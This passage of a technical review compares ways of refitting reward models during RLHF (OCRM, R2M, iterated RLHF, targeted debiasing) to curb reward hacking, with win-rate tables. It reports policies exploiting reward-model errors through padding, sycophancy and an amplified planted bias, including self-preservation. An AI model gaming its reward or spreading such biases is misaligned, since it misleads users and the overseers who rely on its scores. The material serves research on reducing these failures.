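Ackermann and colleagues tested OCRM on Reddit summaries and on short general instructions from AlpacaFarm. They used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model to label about 278,000 pairs of SFT answers, and later as the gold judge. After every 100,000 training samples, they refitted the reward model, reset PPO's critic and optimiser, and made the current policy the new KL reference. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the gold judge preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer. The "standard" column is PPO, or GRPO for the largest policy.

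| Task | Policy | SFT | DPO | Standard | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Instructions | Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
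| Instructions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Two refits beat standard training in every row, by 9 to 28 points on summaries and by about 3 on instructions. The 28-point gain is partly due to a poor PPO run, which also finished far behind DPO. Only the first row averages three seeds, but its 10.7-point gain is several times the spread between seeds. The result also held when GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the pairs and judged the summaries, with win rates of 57.0% for PPO, 62.9% after one refit and 70.4% after two.

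Ackermann and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient β for PPO on the summarization task and left their own method, OCRM, at its default. A lower β improved PPO's gold reward, but no setting matched OCRM.

The method combines both kinds of fix, however, and a single-seed test on Pythia 1B separated their effects. PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and resetting the critic and optimiser raised that only to 60.0%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. Moving the reference therefore accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained with one refit, and 7.9 of the 12.1 gained with two.

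That fits the nearly equal weights. The win rate ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% as the exponent varied between 0.001 and 0.03, with no trend, against 64.4% for PPO in the same comparison. The sweep has no run with an exponent of zero, which would refit the reward model with equal weights, so the small remaining gain could come from replacing the reward model partway through with one that has different random errors, which would stop the policy from continuing to exploit the old ones. In later experiments on gradient regularisation, by the same first author as OCRM, reference resets alone also improved Pythia 1B's summaries a great deal.

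Additional refits brought smaller gains. In another single-seed run, the win rate was 68.6% after one refit, 71.7% after two, 74.4% after three and 74.9% after four. On the instruction task, output diversity fell slightly, from 11.9 distinct meanings in 20 answers to 11.3 after two refits.

Refitting can also make the policy worse. The researchers compared OCRM with an earlier method that samples ten new answers per prompt, groups them by meaning and labels an answer from the largest group as better than one from another group. A policy trained on the resulting reward model did worse than plain PPO in three of four settings. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on summaries, it scored 72.8%, against 80.5% for PPO. The new answers came from the right distribution, but the most common meaning is a poor guide to quality. The researchers had to write their own version of the earlier method, which may have put it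 at some disadvantage.

### Showing the reward model what the policy computes

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step. An ordinary reward model takes only the text of an answer as input. R2M also gives it the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers the policy computes for each token before choosing the next one.

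The hidden states contain some information about reward hacking. For 100 prompts, the researchers sorted answers by hand into hacked and normal ones and measured how similar their hidden states were. Similarity averaged 0.67 among hacked answers and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups.

R2M adds a small attention module that picks out relevant parts of the hidden states and turns them into a second set of features, ĥ. The final layer then scores a blend of these with the reward model's own features, h:

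h_new = (1 − ω) · ĥ + ω · h.

The weight ω starts at 1 and falls along a cosine curve to a floor of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the policy, so the hidden states never make up more than 40% of the blend. After each policy update, R2M trains the attention module and the final layer and keeps the rest of the reward model frozen.

R2M needs no one to label the answers. It takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group as the chosen and rejected answers and trains on them with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A second loss term favors scores that set a few answers in the group apart, because late in training the answers become so alike that they all score nearly the same.

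A reward model that learns from its own rankings seems likely to repeat its mistakes. If it scores a padded answer highest, that answer becomes the preferred one in the next training pair. R2M has no outside information to reverse that ranking, so any correction has to come from patterns in the hidden states.

Even so, the gains were substantial. Huang and colleagues trained two chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B, with a strong public reward model and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each answer with a reference model's. They also trained Pythia 2.8B to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. The table shows win rates in percent with RLOO as the training algorithm. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

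| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3-8B | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 22.9 | 42.3 |
| RLOO, original reward model | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Reward model first retrained on preference pairs | 22.8 | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Final layer retrained at every step | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M, new module left untrained | 15.8 | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

R2M had the best score in every column. The Llama policy's answers were about 8% shorter than with the original reward model, so longer answers do not explain its gain. Its MT-Bench score rose only from 7.1 to 7.3.

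On summaries, the two simpler forms of retraining each lowered the win rate by about 8 points compared with leaving the reward model alone, although both had helped slightly on dialogue. The results with GRPO were nearly the same. A developer who checked only the dialogue benchmark would have thought both refits were modest improvements.

The wider spread of scores from R2M's reward model could partly explain its gain by training the policy harder, but it can't be the whole explanation. R2M trains the reward model on the answers it scored highest and lowest, which pushes its scores further apart, and under RLOO larger gaps act like a lower β. The R2M policies did move further from their starting point than the ordinary ones. But standard GRPO divides out the spread, and R2M gained about as much with GRPO as with RLOO (6.1 points on Llama in both cases).

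The hidden states themselves seem to matter, because replacing them with random noise lowered Llama's win rate to 25.4%, below its win rate with the original reward model. Training with R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. Huang and colleagues found higher quality but did not count any particular hack before and after training, so their results don't show how much hacking R2M suppressed.

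### When good answers carry the bias

Both methods assume that better scoring can separate quality from the hack. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a case in which this is hard. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. The keyword "AI" stands for any bias that accompanies good answers. The researchers got similar results with best-of-n selection for brand promotion, political propaganda and self-preservation.

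GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a preference pair. In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Human labellers produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. When two answers had otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it was not favouring the keyword itself.

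A reward model fitted to these pairs can't separate the effects of the two differences on the preference. It gave the higher score to the answer with the keyword in 77% of new pairs with otherwise similar content. PPO then raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%, and the win rate against the starting policy rose too.

Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist this kind of error.

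InfoRM adds an information bottleneck to the reward model. The model compresses each answer into an internal code, and training penalizes the amount of information the code retains, so details that don't help predict people's choices should drop out. Nobody has to name the unwanted features in advance. In this dataset, though, the keyword predicts the choices very well, so the bottleneck is unlikely to discard it.

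A robust reward model (RRM) is meant to separate the qualities that make an answer suit its prompt from features that don't depend on the prompt. Its training data includes extra pairs that mix answers to different prompts. These pairs train the model to score a relevant answer above a fluent answer to the wrong question, and features such as length appear in both the preferred and rejected answers.

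The third, WARM, averages the weights of several reward models. The table shows the highest values Hahm and colleagues report for each during PPO training.

| Reward model | Answers with the bias | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 19% | 50% |
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |

InfoRM and RRM limited the bias, but they also prevented most of the improvement. A developer could get a similar result by stopping an ordinary run early. On a straight line from the starting policy to WARM's result, a bias rate of 59% would correspond to a win rate of about 70%, and 67% to about 74%. InfoRM and RRM fall slightly below that line. However, the line probably overstates WARM's win rate at those bias rates, because its win rate was still rising after the bias had reached 100%. The fairest conclusion is that neither alternative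 clearly improved the trade-off. In best-of-n selection, the three reward models had almost identical curves for both bias and win rate.

An unbiased reward model would not have solved the problem either. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar. With best-of-n selection, the keyword still became more common, because the policy's good answers contained it. When the researchers made the biased and unbiased answers similar in quality, the bias stopped growing.

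They also used reward models fitted to the biased pairs to train two ordinary models, which did not associate the keyword with quality. At the checkpoint with the best win rate, the share of answers containing the keyword had risen from 10% to 21% for Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% for Llama-3.2-3B. The faulty reward model therefore does some harm on its own, but much less than when the policy itself associates the keyword with quality.

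In this situation, the reward has to count against the bias, as an additive penalty would. Hahm and colleagues didn't test a penalty, although the keyword is easy to detect. A penalty might lower quality at first, because the policy's unbiased answers are poor and it would have to learn to write good ones without the keyword. Their setup is deliberately extreme, and they leave open whether such a strong link arises in normal training.

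### Several rounds with fresh labels

Iterated RLHF is the most thorough form of refitting. Developers collect new comparisons of the trained policy's answers, fit a new reward model and train the policy again. Gao and colleagues predicted from their curve that the gain would grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds of retraining on their biased policy. After each round, they sampled four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts from the best policy so far and had GPT-4.1 rank them. They added the resulting preference pairs to all the earlier ones, trained a new reward model on the combined set and restarted the policy from its original weights. Restarting kept the policy from carrying a learned bias into the next round, but also erased everything useful it had learned.

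The bias rose as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much more slowly in the fifth. The win rate also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

The pooled data can explain both effects. The best policy mentioned "AI" in nearly every answer, so both answers in a new pair usually contained the keyword, and such a pair can't train the reward model to favour it. By the fifth round, the pool had grown to 15,360 pairs. If none of the new pairs had the original imbalance, the share of pairs with it would have fallen from 41% to 14%. But the new pairs also mostly compare one good answer with another, which dilutes the contrast between good and poor answers and may be why the fifth policy learned more slowly.

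Fresh labels thus removed the reward model's preference for the keyword only by diluting it, since they never showed that an answer could be good without the keyword. Pairs that showed this directly would probably have worked faster. In the OCRM runs, which had no such built-in bias and continued the policy from one round to the next, the first refits brought the largest gains.

### Debiasing with targeted pairs

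Developers who want to build such pairs first need to know what the reward model wrongly rewards. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to find out. This explainer reads two answers that the reward model scored differently and proposes behaviours that might explain the gap, such as restating the question. Another model then adds the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first score rises and the second falls, and the explainer is trained to produce more explanations like those that pass. In the best case, 48% of its proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o.

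From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six suspect preferences:

- padding
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's details back to them
- extending the answer beyond the question
- sounding decisive
- adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges

They then took existing preference pairs, left the preferred answer unchanged, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected one to include one of the six. After filtering out failed rewrites, they fine-tuned three reward models on the remaining pairs. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

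RewardHackBench tests whether a reward model resists hacked answers, and JudgeBiasBench tests for a wider set of biases. JudgeBench measures general judging ability. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-Llama-3 | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Targeted pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
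| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Targeted pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Targeted pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

Targeted pairs raised resistance to hacks by 7.6, 8.5 and 1.0 points, but ordinary pairs produced 60% to 70% of each gain. The targeted pairs made more difference on JudgeBiasBench for the two weaker reward models. The strongest reward model had little left to gain from either kind of data.

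General judging ability barely changed. JudgeBench scores rose by 1.7 points for one reward model and fell by 1.3 and 0.4 for the other two, which could easily be noise. Ordinary pairs had a side effect that the averages hide, as they made all three reward models worse at rejecting sycophantic answers, by 2.4 to 5.2 points. Targeted pairs avoided this for two of the models, but the Skywork model still lost 2.4 points.

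Several of the six behaviours are sometimes useful. An uncertainty range is good practice when the numbers support it, and repeating a user's constraints can show that the answer respects them. A reward model that discounts these features in every context could push a policy toward curt or overconfident answers, much as the length penalty did in Lamparth et al.'s experiment. He et al. tested the reward models on fixed answers and did not train a policy against them, so the benefit for a policy is unknown. Baldo et al.'s retrained counselling reward model also kept its accuracy on ordinary pairs, but the policy trained on it still hacked.

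### What retraining costs

The methods differ most in who supplies the labels and in whether the policy has to start again.

| Method | New labels | Reward-model training | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCRM | None | Full refit every 100,000 samples | Continues |
| R2M | None, uses its own rankings | Small module and final layer, at every step | Continues |
| Iterated RLHF, as run by Hahm and colleagues | 2,560 ranked prompts per round | Full refit on a growing pool | Restarts each round |
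| Targeted debiasing | Automatic rewrites of existing pairs | One fine-tuning run | Needs a new run or a mid-run switch |

Extra compute is often a minor drawback of refitting the reward model. Three stages of OCRM took 653 minutes on eight A100 processors, 19% longer than the 549 minutes for ordinary PPO. Generating answers and learning from them took most of the time in both cases. Each refit took about 10 minutes to compute the weights and 42 minutes to train the reward model.

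R2M is even lighter, because its attention module has about 34 million weights with an 8-billion-parameter policy and reward model, and the policy already produces the hidden states. These states can be a lot of data to send between machines when the two models run separately, although Huang and colleagues describe a way to send only a short summary.

Iterated RLHF costs far more because five rounds required rankings for 15,360 prompts and five complete policy runs. GPT-4.1 produced the rankings cheaply, but getting them from human experts would not be cheap.

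OCRM needs the SFT model's probability for every answer in the preference data, which can't be computed if the answers came from people or a closed model. R2M ties its reward model to one policy, so a team that trains several policies can't share it across them as easily as an ordinary reward model.

Refitting too often can also hurt. With OCRM, refitting every 100,000 samples gave better results than refitting more often. PPO's critic has to learn to predict the new scores after each refit, and its predictions stayed poor for roughly the first 20,000 samples. RLOO and GRPO have no critic, which may help explain why R2M can update at every step.

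After every change to the reward model, developers must also recalculate the reference scores for LSC and retune β and any other setting that depends on the model's scores. If the new scores spread twice as widely, for example, a 0.5-point penalty for needless lists has half its former effect. With R2M, the scoring changes throughout the run, so a rising reward curve may reflect more generous scoring instead of better answers. Developers then need an outside measure of quality to track progress, whereas a fixed transformation of a fixed reward model keeps scores from different steps comparable.
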